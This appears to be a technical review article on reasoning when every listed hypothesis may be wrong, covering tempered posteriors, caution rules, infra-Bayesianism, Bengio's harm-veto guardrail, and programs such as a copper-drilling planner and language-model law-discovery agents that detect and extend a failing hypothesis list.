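Length-based priors also rule out the earlier example of failed convergence. In that example, each new hypothesis gets a smaller prior than the one before it, regardless of how many past tosses it lists. If the prior instead halves for each listed toss, this cancels the hypothesis's likelihood advantage over a fair coin. Stating how many tosses are in the list takes extra bits, which lower the prior further.

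For this to work, the gambler has to choose the rule for measuring length before she sees the data. She also has to reject descriptions such as "the sequence in my notebook", which are short only because they refer to the data. Many useful ideas, such as that the test strips are contaminated, have no obvious length in bits.

Scoring a new hypothesis only on later data avoids these problems, because the reasoner doesn't need to know how the proposer arrived at it. This is safer when the proposer is a language model that has read all the data and can write hundreds of candidates. But the reasoner has to wait for new data, which can be impractical if each observation is expensive or no more are coming.

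The gambler can avoid much of the delay by planning ahead and holding some tosses back. She shows her friend only the first ten, of which, say, seven were heads, and hides the other ten. If the friend proposes C, it gets no credit for the first ten but full credit for the hidden ten. If seven of those are also heads, they favour C over B by about 6 to 1. A hypothesis that lists the first ten tosses exactly and guesses the next ten at random would get them all right only about once in a thousand tries. She can use the hidden tosses this way only once, because a friend who hears how each proposal scored can adjust the next one to fit them.

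## Predicting and acting while no listed model is trusted

The gambler has to decide how to bet while she searches for a better model or waits for new tosses. After 14 heads in 20, her overall forecast slightly favours heads, so she bets on heads. She can calculate that forecast only because her none-of-the-above state, the average over all biases, gives a probability for the next toss. In many problems, the state gives no probabilities for the effects of the agent's actions. A doctor who sees that a patient's symptoms fit none of the diseases on her list may be almost sure that the illness is missing from it, and still not know whether the usual drug would help or harm.

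### Weakening the evidence

One response is to let the data count for less when comparing the listed models. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power $w$, usually below 1. Jewson writes it as

$$\pi_w(\theta\mid y)=\frac{\pi(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta)^{w}}{\int\pi(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta)^{w}\,d\theta},$$

where $\pi(\theta)$ is the prior. For the two coin models with even prior odds, the tempered odds are the Bayes factor raised to the power $w$.

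| Power $w$ | Odds of B against A after 14 heads in 20 | Odds after 70 heads in 100 | Probability of heads on toss 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,900 to 1 | 2 × 10¹⁷ to 1 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 54 to 1 | 460 million to 1 | 0.396 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 to 1 | 54 to 1 | 0.338 |
| 0 | Even | Even | 0.300 |

A power of 0.5 has the same effect as halving the number of tosses, so confidence in B still grows, but half as fast. Lowering the power makes the prediction worse, because it shifts probability back to A, which is further than B from the true 0.7. No power gives heads a probability above 0.4, so the gambler always bets on tails and loses an average of 40 cents a toss.

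Tempering is better at widening intervals that are too narrow. If a model assumes a variance of 1 for measurements whose true variance is 4, a power of 1/4 doubles the interval to its correct width. Jewson lists several ways to choose the power, such as matching how often the intervals contain the right value in repeated samples. But a single power can't in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter.

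White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, describe Safe Bayes, which lowers the power on the likelihood when the model predicts badly. They point out that tempered posteriors can still narrow around a wrong answer as data accumulate. McLatchie and Fong (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, show that the choice of power has no meaningful effect on predictions once the sample is moderately large. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in the standard linear model with normal noise, the p-value from such a check can't distinguish one power from another. This is a problem for Zafar and Nicholls's proposal to choose the power by a posterior predictive check.

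The predictively oriented posteriors of McLatchie and colleagues avoid some of this because they can keep a blend of parameter values. White and colleagues applied the approach to a computer model of a pollutant spreading through porous ground, and added an adjustable correction to the model's simplified equations. They got better predictive ranges and less biased estimates than with standard inference. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) derives an approximation that ordinary sampling methods can use, which makes the calculation easier. These methods don't help the gambler, because a blend of A and B can't give heads a probability above 0.4 either.

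### A robot that learns less from what it can't explain

A machine that learns from people can treat a poor fit as a reason to change its mind less. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, tried this with a robot arm that carried a cup of coffee. The robot assumed that the person wanted to minimise a cost, $C_\theta$, made up of features such as speed, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop. It had to infer the weights $\theta$ on these features. It gave a movement $x$ the probability

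$$P(x\mid\theta,\beta)=\frac{e^{-\beta C_\theta(x)}}{\sum_{x'}e^{-\beta C_\theta(x')}} .$$

The robot also estimates a second unknown, $\beta$, which the paper calls situational confidence. A high $\beta$ means that people move almost perfectly for their purpose. At $\beta=0$ the model is pure noise, because every movement is equally probable whatever the person wants. If every $\theta$ fits best with a low $\beta$, the robot has evidence that the person cares about something missing from its list.

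Twelve people guided the robot arm through demonstrations. When they steered the cup clear of the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. Then they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a goal missing from the robot's set of candidates. The robot correctly spread its belief over all 19 sets of weights, at the lowest level of confidence. But when the people started from a different position, with the arm's start and end unchanged, some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop. From those paths, the robot became confident that they were trying to avoid the laptop.

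A faster version learned during the movement, from people pushing the arm. It compared each push with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A sideways shove looks wasteful to a robot that knows only about height above the table, so it lowers the robot's confidence. The robot then changed its weights by the rule

$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\,p\,\big(\Phi_{\text{push}}-\Phi_{\text{plan}}\big).$$

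Here $\Phi_{\text{push}}$ and $\Phi_{\text{plan}}$ are the features of the pushed and planned paths, $\alpha$ is a step size, and $p$ is the probability that the known features explain the push. A standard learner always sets $p$ to 1. Bobu and colleagues used pushes from 12 other people, who had been told what to correct, to estimate how $p$ depends on the confidence score.

Another 12 people, none of whom had used the robot, compared this learner with the standard one in four tasks. The robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. It had the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. When the feature was missing, the cautious learner ended significantly closer to the desired movement. When the robot had the feature, the two learners did not differ significantly, so the caution did little harm.

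Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious learner, but they did not rate it significantly better at finishing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot with no feature for the cup's angle can't learn to hold the cup upright by ignoring corrections.

The tasks were simple and had few features. Bobu and colleagues expected detection to become harder with a richer set of objectives, since one of them will usually fit any single push. Their score also can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of how people make mistakes. They suggested that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask for clarification, and they hoped to build robots that would switch to a larger set of objectives, which would make low confidence a trigger for regeneration.

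### Caution that grows as the models fail

The robot used poor fit to decide how much to learn. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, uses it to decide how cautiously to act. The agent updates the probabilities of the listed models by Bayes' rule as usual, but evaluates an action $a$ by

$$V(a)=\sum_q \mu(q)\,\min_{p}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{p}[u(a)]+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,D(p\,\|\,q)\right\},$$

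where $\mu(q)$ is the posterior probability of model $q$, $u(a)$ is the payoff, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each listed model, the agent imagines an opponent who replaces it with a less favourable distribution $p$ but pays a penalty for moving far from it. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the penalty is prohibitive and the agent maximises expected payoff. A large $\lambda$ makes departures cheap, and the agent prepares for something close to the worst case.

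The new part is a rule for $\lambda$. After $t$ observations,

$$\lambda_t=\frac{L_t}{c\,t},$$

where $L_t$ is the logarithm of how much better the best unlisted alternative fits the data than the best listed model does, and $c$ is a constant. The agent needs a broad set of alternatives to calculate $L_t$, but only to measure fit, and doesn't need a prior over them. Taking the best of many alternatives always flatters them a little. If the list is right, though, dividing by $t$ makes this advantage disappear.

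In Lanzani's simplest example, an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. Winning pays 1, losing costs 1, and staying out pays nothing. The two listed models give heads a probability of 0.9 and 0.4, but the true probability is 0.6. An ordinary Bayesian settles on the 0.4 model, bets on tails and loses an average of 0.2 a round, which it could have avoided by staying out.

For this bet, the inner minimum is $-\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\mathbb{E}_q[e^{-\lambda u}]$. Under the 0.4 model, it is positive only while $\lambda$ is below $\log 1.5$, or 0.405. In the long run $\lambda$ settles at $0.081/c$, where 0.081 is the divergence of that model from the truth. The agent therefore stops betting if $c$ is below 0.2.

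The same calculation applies to the gambler with models A and B. With $c=0.2$, she stops betting once more than about 60% of the tosses land heads. If 55% land heads, she keeps betting on tails and losing 10 cents a toss. To keep her long-run loss below 5 cents a toss, she would need a $c$ of about 0.08.

Lanzani proves that for any tolerance, there is a $c$ that keeps the agent's long-run average payoff within that tolerance of what it could guarantee whatever happened. With the same $c$, if a listed model is right or very nearly right, the agent does almost as well in the long run as someone who knew the truth. The right $c$ can differ from problem to problem, and the proof requires that one listed model fits best whatever the agent does.

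Dividing by $t$ matters when the list is wrong and the agent's behaviour settles down. In that case, an agent whose $\lambda$ grows too slowly ends up trusting the closest wrong model completely, as an ordinary Bayesian does. An agent who divides by $\sqrt t$ instead ends up planning for the worst outcome possible under the listed models. In some problems neither agent can have both guarantees.

Behaviour may never settle down. Lanzani gives the example of a central bank whose models leave out the fact that an aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. Under a cautious policy the models fit well, so the bank's concern that they are wrong fades and it becomes aggressive. The models then fit badly, the concern returns, and the bank goes back to a cautious policy.

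Caution about a model that fits the data poorly can make the resulting error smaller or larger. Taxpayers who assume a flat rate work too much, and wariness about a bill they can't explain reduces the error by making them work less. A buyer who doesn't realise that sellers with better goods ask higher prices already bids too low. If the buyer's model fits the data poorly, caution lowers the bids further, because bidding nothing is the only option with a certain result.

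### The worst case over a set

Infra-Bayesianism, which dates from posts on the AI Alignment Forum in 2020, always plans for the worst case but limits what the worst case can be. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) defines an imprecise belief as a closed convex set $\Psi$ of probability distributions (convex means that it includes every mixture of its members). The expected value of a payoff $f$ is the lowest that any member gives:

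$$\mathbb{E}_{\Psi}[f]=\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f].$$

A hypothesis can then be a partial description, such as "on every toss, heads has a probability of at least 0.6". This is true of the 0.7 coin, even though 0.7 isn't on the list. The agent only needs its list to include a true statement about the world that is specific enough to act on, not an exact model.

If "at least 0.6" is true, betting a dollar on heads wins at least 20 cents a toss on average. An agent with low regret against every hypothesis on its list will, over time, earn at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. Here it would earn 40 cents a toss on average, because the coin lands heads more often than the hypothesis guarantees.

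The strength of the guarantee depends on the sets on the list. If the only true hypothesis is "anything can happen", every bet might lose, so the agent doesn't bet. For example, the machine that repeats HTHTT makes some tosses certain to land tails, so "the probability of heads is at least 0.6 on every toss" is false. An agent without a hypothesis about order then has no guarantee of profit, even though the sequence is perfectly predictable. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that these agents do better on worst-case robustness, the measure they are designed for. How much worse they do in ordinary conditions depends mostly on how wide the sets are.

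### A value for consequences nobody has conceived

Planning for the worst case assumes that the agent can describe the possible outcomes. The economists Karni and Vierø (2017) drop this assumption in *Awareness of unawareness*. They add "none of the above" to the list of consequences instead of the list of models, and let the decision-maker assign it a utility.

Their example compares an established drug with a new one that tests suggest is more effective. Each drug can succeed, fail, or have a side effect that nobody has imagined, written $x$. This gives nine combinations of results, four of which involve only known consequences. A patient who thinks that long use has ruled out surprises from the old drug gives zero probability to every combination in which that drug produces $x$.

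Suppose she thinks the old drug works 70% of the time. The new one works 75% of the time, fails 15% of the time, and does something unforeseen in the other 10%. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, she prefers the new drug when

$$0.75+0.10\,u(x)>0.70,$$

that is, when $u(x)$ is above −0.5. She takes it if an unforeseen result seems, on balance, no worse than an ordinary failure. If she thinks it would probably be a disaster, she stays with the old one. A model without $x$ would have to describe the new drug as simply better or worse.

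Karni and Vierø derive this utility from choices and describe it as a measure of fear or excitement about the unknown. This requires bets that somebody can settle, so they allow a promise to pay "whatever new consequence turns up" only in cases where one does. When a new consequence appears, it splits off from $x$, and the probability of further surprises can fall or rise. For example, exploring an unmapped region left fewer regions to explore, while discovering the structure of DNA opened up new questions. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the framework to decisions over many periods.

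The theory makes the patient's attitude explicit and keeps her choices consistent. But neither the theory nor data about known outcomes can determine whether $u(x)$ should be −0.5 or −50. For a catastrophic risk, the decision may depend entirely on this number.

### A veto for every plausible theory

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a rule for AI systems that doesn't require assigning a value to the unknown. The system tracks all the plausible explanations of its data and refuses any action that at least one of them predicts would cause major harm. If the correct explanation is among them and predicts such harm, the system will refuse the action.

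Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, turn this into a bound. Let the true theory have a prior $P(i^*)$. By the same kind of argument that limits false alarms, the chance that its posterior ever falls below $\delta P(i^*)$ is at most $\delta$. The system ranks its theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that holds at least a share $\alpha$ of the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it. Call the kept set $I^\alpha$. If $\alpha<\delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory is in this set at every step, and so

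$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\le\max_{i\in I^\alpha}P(\text{harm}\mid i).$$

To keep the risk of failure below 5% when the true theory has a prior of 2%, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.001. The set may then include many unlikely theories, any one of which is enough to block an action. The bound doesn't require independent observations, which matters for an agent whose actions influence what it observes.

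They tested the rule on a simulated game with ten options, whose rewards depended on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the game, so seeking reward conflicted with safety. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 moves. With a small $\alpha$, the agent rarely died, but it earned little because the rule rejected almost every action. When $\alpha$ was near 1, the rule blocked few actions and the agent often died.

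Even a guardrail given the true string had a high death rate when it allowed a 10% risk per move, because the risk accumulates. At 10% each, 25 moves would lead to an explosion 93% of the time. The true string was always among the 1,024 candidates, so the experiment measures what is lost through caution when the list is complete and doesn't test an incomplete list.

If the true theory isn't on the list, its prior is zero, so no positive $\alpha$ meets the condition and the guarantee no longer holds. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent observations, the theories closest to the truth can replace the true one in the convergence result. But the bound then applies to the harm those theories predict, and a theory can fit past data better than its rivals and still be wrong about harm.

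Suppose an action causes an accident whenever the coin lands heads, and the system refuses it if any plausible model puts the risk above 50%. The list contains A, B and a model with a heads probability of 0.95, all with equal priors, and $\alpha$ is 1%. After 14 heads in 20, the 0.95 model has a posterior of about 6%, so the system refuses the action. After 35 heads in 50, its posterior is 0.09%, so the system drops it. The highest risk among the remaining models is B's 40%, so the extra data has led the system to allow an action that causes an accident 70% of the time.

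Adding the average over all biases would restore the veto, because after 35 heads in 50 it predicts heads with a probability of 69%. But a none-of-the-above state has no such prediction for an action nobody has tried. If the designer assumes it always predicts harm, the system cannot act until the reserved probability falls below the cut-off. Assuming it never predicts harm leaves the system as exposed as before.

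Bengio calls missing hypotheses "the really serious danger", since a system that includes too many wrong ones is merely overcautious. The proposal assumes that the list includes the correct theory, or at least the best one a human could conceive. To approach this, the system would read all the theories in the scientific literature and search for others with a sampler that favours exploration. If that worked, the system would miss only theories that people had also missed. This guarantee would still be useful, because any plausible human theory that predicted harm could stop the action, but it would not protect against a harm that nobody has thought of.

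### Safety, lost performance and learning

The table shows how these responses differ on the coin problem. It assumes that 70% of tosses land heads and that the gambler can bet a dollar on either side or not bet.

| Response | What she does in the long run | Average result per toss |
|---|---|---|
| Tempered posterior, any power | Bets on tails | Loses 40 cents |
| Ignoring data the list can't explain, as the robot does | Keeps even odds on A and B, bets on tails | Loses 40 cents |
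| Veto on bets that A or B expects to lose | Bets on tails | Loses 40 cents |
| Lanzani's criterion with $c=0.2$ | Doesn't bet | Nothing |
| Worst case over every bias | Doesn't bet | Nothing |
| Worst case, with "at least 0.6" on the list | Bets on heads | Wins 40 cents |
| Bayes' rule with the average over all biases | Bets on heads | Wins 40 cents |

The first three lose as much as an ordinary Bayesian because they still take their predictions from A and B. The veto is the most worrying, since it is meant for cases where mistakes are catastrophic, yet it fails when all the listed models are wrong in the same direction. Only the last two make money, because both include some description of what else the coin might be. When the agent can write such a description, using it is better than being cautious in general.

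When it can't, Lanzani's criterion seems the best of these rules, because it becomes less cautious if the list turns out to be right. But it protects the gambler only because she knows she loses nothing by not betting. Many agents have no option they know is safe. The robot fell back on its original plan, which was already wrong in the study, and a doctor who withholds a drug may let the patient die.

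Caution can also stop an agent from learning. The gambler loses no information by not betting, because she sees every toss anyway. But the patient who stays on the old drug learns nothing about the new one, and the investor who keeps her money out of the market has the same problem. Lanzani's central bank does return to the aggressive policy and sees the results, but its list of models never changes, so it repeats the same cycle. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could reduce overcaution.

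If somebody can answer, it is even better for the robot to stop and ask, because asking is safe in most settings and may reveal the missing objective. The doctor's equivalent is a blood test, which carries little risk whatever the illness is and may suggest a disease to add to her list.

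## Agents that detect a wrong list and what they achieved

Several working programs detect when their hypotheses have failed, then revise them or request help. Two of them use the two methods described earlier. A drilling planner compares its geological hypotheses with a none-of-the-above hypothesis made of noise, and requests new ideas from geologists when the noise fits the data better. A program that looks for scientific laws checks its own predictions instead of using such a hypothesis, and requests new laws from a language model when the predictions are poor. Nearly all the evidence about these programs comes from simulations in which the researchers knew the right answer.

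### Drilling for copper

A company exploring for copper has to choose where to drill with very little data. Its geologists propose hypotheses about how the ore formed, and the company uses them to judge which holes are worth drilling. Mern, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent prospector v2.0*, consider it more likely than not that the early hypotheses are all wrong. They built a planner meant to detect this before the company has spent much on drilling.

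The planner was tested on simulated maps of 32 by 32 cells. The ore layer is thicker inside a graben, a trench where the ground has sunk between faults, and richer inside zones that copper-bearing fluids have altered. Each of the four hypotheses specifies one or two grabens and one or two altered zones. The hypotheses don't specify where these features lie, so the planner also keeps a probability distribution over their positions. Each hole gives the thickness and grade of the ore at one spot. The planner then updates by Bayes' rule and chooses whether to drill again, abandon the site or commit to a mine, based on expected profit and taking into account what later holes might reveal.

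The fifth hypothesis, the null, describes ground with no spatial structure. Each hole is an independent draw from a fixed distribution $q$ of thickness $t$ and grade $g$, wherever it lies, so after $n$ holes the log-likelihood is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q(t_i,g_i).$$

Mern and colleagues made $q$ a mixture of normal distributions, chosen so that its values had roughly the same histogram as the true deposit's. This gave the null hypothesis an advantage it wouldn't have in real exploration, where $q$ would have to be based on whatever is known about the range of values in the area.

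The planner counts a geological hypothesis as falsified when the data become much more likely under the null than under that hypothesis. If this happens to every hypothesis on the list, the list is wrong, because the null is certainly false too ("geology is not random"). The planner compares likelihoods without giving the null, its none-of-the-above hypothesis, a prior probability. Mern and colleagues don't say how large the likelihood ratio has to be.

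Comparing a list with a noise hypothesis is normally a weak test of the list, but it works better here because the geological hypotheses make sharp predictions. Thickness averages 7.5 inside a trench and 1.0 outside, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Suppose three holes in a line find thick, thin and thick rock. A single trench can't cover both thick spots and miss the thin one, so under a one-trench hypothesis, one of the readings is 65 standard deviations from its expected value. A noise hypothesis that ignores location fits the readings far better. Grade is less informative because its average differs between altered and unaltered rock by less than one standard deviation, but the simulation also assumes that a hole directly shows which kind of zone it is in.

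In one example, the null overtook two of the three wrong hypotheses after 2 holes and the third after 7, leaving only the correct hypothesis. But the caption says the null eventually became more likely than any human hypothesis, which is hard to reconcile with the correct one remaining. The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate, which would help here.

The main experiments used 17 simulated deposits, each with two trenches and two altered zones. The baseline was a standard 6 by 6 grid of holes, and the decision whether to mine was made only after all 36 results were in. When the correct hypothesis was on the list, the planner reached the same accuracy with less than half as many holes.

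Mern and colleagues then removed the correct hypothesis. In an example run without the null, the planner had no hypothesis with a second altered zone, so it concluded that the ore was not worth mining and abandoned a very profitable deposit. With the null, the planner's holes exposed all the wrong hypotheses sooner, on average, than the grid's did. Drilling on the grid never revealed that the whole list was wrong, even after 36 holes.

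The spacing of the holes is a likely reason. Grid holes are five or six cells apart, while the simulated rock is correlated over only about three cells, so a wrong hypothesis can often fit the data by having its boundaries fall between the holes. The planner drilled where the result affected profit, and this exposed wrong hypotheses as a by-product.

The experiments end when the agent warns that its list is wrong. Humans have to supply the new hypotheses, and nobody measured how much money the warning saved or how good the geologists' next list would have been. Mern and colleagues report that the program helped to characterise a very rich copper deposit in Zambia in 2023, but they can't publish the details while KoBold Metals is still appraising it. Three of the five authors worked for KoBold, so the claim about real drilling is supported only by the developers' own report.

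### A language model that extends the list

In 2024, Mern and colleagues wrote that no AI could "magically invent new hypotheses". Language models have since taken over that job in several programs. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, describes one that looks for laws in the form of equations or simulations. It repeats five steps:

1. Fit every law on the list to all the data and give each a weight.
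2. Run the experiment on which the weighted laws disagree most.
3. Compare the leading law's predictions with the measurements.
4. If the typical error is above a threshold, ask a language model for new laws. The request includes the data and, on some tasks, the errors of the current laws.
5. Fit the new laws to all the data, recalculate the weights and drop the laws with the lowest.

The language model only proposes the form of a law, and ordinary numerical methods do all the fitting and weighting. In the chemistry tests, a law with $C$ adjustable constants, fitted to $N$ observations with total squared error $\text{RSS}$, gets a weight proportional to $e^{-\text{BIC}/2}$, where

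$$\text{BIC}=N\log\frac{\text{RSS}}{N}+C\log N .$$

This approximates the marginal likelihood. With 15 observations, an extra constant has to reduce the squared error by about 17% to offset the penalty for adding it.

The weights always sum to one, because Murphy keeps no probability for laws outside the list. The program notices trouble only through its check on the leading law. For measurement $y_j$ and prediction $\hat y_j$, the relative error is

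$$r_j=\frac{|y_j-\hat y_j|}{\max(|y_j|,c)},$$

where $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The program takes the median of these errors, so that a few bad measurements don't set off the alarm. But a law can then pass while being badly wrong about almost half the data. With 25 observations, 13 good predictions are enough, whatever happens on the other 12. Murphy acknowledges that the median can delay the search for new laws after a single informative failure. In the chemistry tests, the check also uses errors left over from the previous fit, so a surprising result may have no effect until one experiment later.

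### Two expansions in a chemistry test

ChemBench is a set of 57 simulated chemical reactions. The program must find how a reaction's speed depends on seven inputs, including temperature, acidity and the concentrations of several substances. Nine of the reactions follow textbook laws, and the other 48 combine several mechanisms. The program starts with the nine textbook laws, up to 12 suggestions from the language model and three measurements. It then chooses 22 more experiments.

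In one run that Murphy shows in detail, the true law combined a standard enzyme reaction with an inhibitor and a temperature effect. After the sixth observation the fit was poor, so the program requested new laws and kept five, which brought the list to 14. After the eighth, it cut the list to six. After the fifteenth, the fit was poor again, and three new laws replaced three old ones. One of the new laws then ranked first, and the prediction error fell sharply.

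The program shortens its list only when the leading law has more than 90% of the weight and a median error of at most 5%. The leading law therefore met both conditions when the program cut the list at the eighth observation, but it was inadequate by the fifteenth. The simulated measurements have only about 1% noise, so a law can meet the 5% tolerance and still be slightly wrong at every point observed so far.

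On ChemBench, the program did much better than LLM-AutoSciLab, an earlier agent that combines a language model with an evolutionary search for equations. A run passes if its error on new conditions, measured on a logarithmic scale, is below 0.05.

| Observations | Runs passed by the Model Discovery Agent | Runs passed by LLM-AutoSciLab | Ratio of squared prediction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 74.9% | 15.8% | 1 to 160 |
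| 25 | 78.4% | 15.8% | 1 to 285 |

The pass rates cover all 171 runs, but the ratio covers only the 115 in which LLM-AutoSciLab produced a usable law at every sample size. Murphy had corrected a fault that made that agent favour overfitted equations, and the correction cut its error about ninefold at 10 observations. Two simpler baselines, in which a language model read the data and predicted new results directly, also did worse than the new program.

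In a second comparison, Murphy ran the program with only the nine textbook laws and no language model. After 15 observations, the full version's pass rate was 33 percentage points higher. The whole gain came from the 48 reactions whose law was not among the nine, where the difference was 40 points. On the other nine reactions, both versions passed every time, so the extra hypotheses did no visible harm when the list already contained the correct law.

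A language model can't correct a wrong assumption that it isn't allowed to change. In another of Murphy's tests, the program modelled simulated nerve cells whose hidden state fluctuated at random. Four versions shared the same proposed mechanisms and data, but two assumed that the hidden state didn't fluctuate, and these predicted much worse. In one example, the normalised error was 7.41 for a version without random fluctuations and 0.38 for one with them.

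### Bounds chosen after seeing the data

A proposed law comes with a range for each constant, and Murphy warns against letting the language model that proposes the law choose that range after seeing the data. Suppose a constant could lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and the data show that it is close to 5. A uniform prior over the whole range puts most of its weight on values that fit badly. If the model instead proposes a range from 4 to 6, the marginal likelihood rises about fiftyfold, although the equation and its best fit are the same. Doing this for three constants would multiply it by about 125,000.

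The new law would then gain weight through hindsight, like the coin bias that the gambler's friend suggested after seeing the tosses. Murphy therefore describes the weights as approximate guides for prediction, not calibrated Bayes factors. The main ChemBench runs avoid most of the problem because BIC doesn't depend directly on the width of the range. For methods that use the range, Murphy suggests setting it from physical knowledge before results arrive, or judging new bounds only on later data.

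Yuh, Park and colleagues adopted a rule of the first kind for a similar program in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026). Their language model may only label each constant, for example as "positive" or "signed", and a fixed table supplies the prior for each label, so the language model can't narrow a range to fit the data.

But a fixed prior can be wrong too. In an earlier set of tests, Yuh and colleagues gave the program the correct form of a difficult reaction law and had it fit only the constants from 63 observations. One constant had a true value of 50, but in all 27 data sets its central estimate was between 10.7 and 27.6 and the 90% interval excluded 50. The median prediction error was more than 3,000 times as large as when they also supplied the constants.

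They attribute this to the combination of the prior, the way the law was written, the data and the fitting method. The prior probably mattered a good deal. The program's standard prior for a positive constant on this benchmark is centred on 1, and 50 is almost four standard deviations away on a logarithmic scale. The list included the right law, but the prior gave almost no probability to the right constants.

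### Other ways to prompt new hypotheses

Yuh and colleagues' program doesn't check whether every law on its list is wrong. After every experiment, it asks the language model for three new laws, fits them and keeps the 12 laws with the highest marginal likelihood. Every fifth round, the language model may also propose up to two laws that the program dropped earlier, and the program refits these to all the current data. This gives a law that looked poor on 10 observations another chance if it looks good on 30. Murphy's program doesn't bring back a discarded law unless the language model happens to propose it again.

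In one run, the correct law was not among the candidates until after nine observations. It then ranked first, fell behind another law for a while, and later returned to first place. Across four sets of simulated problems, the program had a lower final prediction error than the other agents tested and than direct prediction by a language model. These sets covered chemistry, statistics and ecology, the motion of objects, and altered laws of physics. All the agents used the same language model, and three of the four sets didn't include the meanings of the variables, so the agents couldn't rely on recalling a textbook answer.

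Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, modelled how children solve a puzzle with five locked boxes and 13 keys. The experimenters tell the children that each key opens the box of the same colour. In fact, the number on the key has to match the number of shapes on the box. The model keeps a small set of hypotheses and chooses the key and box that should tell it most. It draws new hypotheses when the effective sample size,

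$$\text{ESS}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

falls below half the number of hypotheses. Here $w_i$ is the weight of hypothesis $i$. With ten hypotheses of equal weight, the effective sample size is 10. If one has 90% of the weight and the others share the rest, it is about 1.2, and the model draws again.

This trigger helps keep a small set of hypotheses varied, but it doesn't detect when all of them are wrong. It responds to weight concentrating on a few hypotheses, not to a bad fit. Suppose all ten hypotheses predict that a key will open a box, and it doesn't. In the model, the right key works only with some probability $\rho$, because a lock may be stiff, so the weight of each hypothesis is multiplied by the same factor, $1-\rho$. That factor cancels under Bayes' rule, so the effective sample size stays at 10 and the model draws no new hypotheses, although all ten predictions just failed.

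A second version of the model, in which a language model writes each hypothesis as a short program, has no such trigger. It revises the worst-fitting hypothesis after every attempt, mainly to limit the cost of calling the language model.

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the cost-benefit rule for regeneration. Its agent forms new hypotheses when a prediction fails or when it lacks information that would change its next decision. A new rule can't guide ordinary actions until it has passed independent tests in several episodes, and the event that suggested it is never enough evidence by itself. If a counterexample appears, the program first narrows the rule to the cases that still support it. If too little support remains, the program stops using the rule but keeps its record so that it can reinstate the rule later.

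Wang and colleagues tested EvoBelief on simulated household tasks against a version that couldn't use learned rules. When neither kept a separate memory of past actions, EvoBelief raised the success rate from 43% to 66% with one language model and from 45% to 76% with another. In a simulated reactor laboratory, where success depended on discovering numerical laws, EvoBelief completed 83% of the normal problems and 58% of the hard ones, while the baselines completed none.

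*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) tests agents on a game where the player must discover a hidden rule about coloured blocks, such as "more red pieces than blue pieces". The player builds a scene, predicts whether it obeys the rule, and then learns the answer. After a correct prediction the player may guess the rule, and if the guess is wrong, the player is shown a counterexample. One of the agents is Bayesian and weights rules proposed by a language model by how well they fit the scenes so far.

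| Program | What prompts new hypotheses | Who proposes them | What happens to old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mern and colleagues | Noise fits better than every hypothesis | Geologists | They fail one by one against the noise |
| Murphy | The leading law's typical error is too large | Language model | Those with low weights drop out |
| Yuh and colleagues | Nothing: it asks every round | Language model | The best 12 stay, and dropped laws can return |
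| Qin and colleagues, first version | Weight concentrates on a few hypotheses | Fixed rules and a random generator | Those with low weights tend to disappear |
| Qin and colleagues, second version | Nothing: it revises after every attempt | Language model | The worst one gets rewritten |
| Wang and colleagues | A failed prediction or an unknown that matters | The agent, from its own experience | Counterexamples narrow, demote or retire them |
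| *Playing ZendoWorld*, Bayesian agent | New scenes, including counterexamples | Language model | Those that fit badly lose weight |

### How much the trigger contributes

None of these studies isolates the effect of the trigger. Murphy's comparison with the nine textbook laws removes the language model, so it measures the benefit of 12 extra laws at the start together with that of asking for more later. Wang and colleagues likewise compare their whole system with one that ignores learned rules.

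Yuh and colleagues varied the information the language model received. It proposed the most useful laws when given both the current weights and the errors of each law, and the least useful when given neither. Qin and colleagues found that removing the generator of new hypotheses made the model fit the children's behaviour much less well. Both results concern how a program proposes hypotheses rather than when it proposes them.

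A direct test would compare two versions of one program, one that requests new candidates after an alarm and one that requests them on a timetable, with the same proposer and the same number of requests. The two chemistry programs come close to this comparison. Murphy's enlarged its list twice in the run described above, while Yuh and colleagues' requests about 100 laws over 30 experiments. But the programs used different language models, selections of reactions and amounts of background information, so their scores can't show which method works better.

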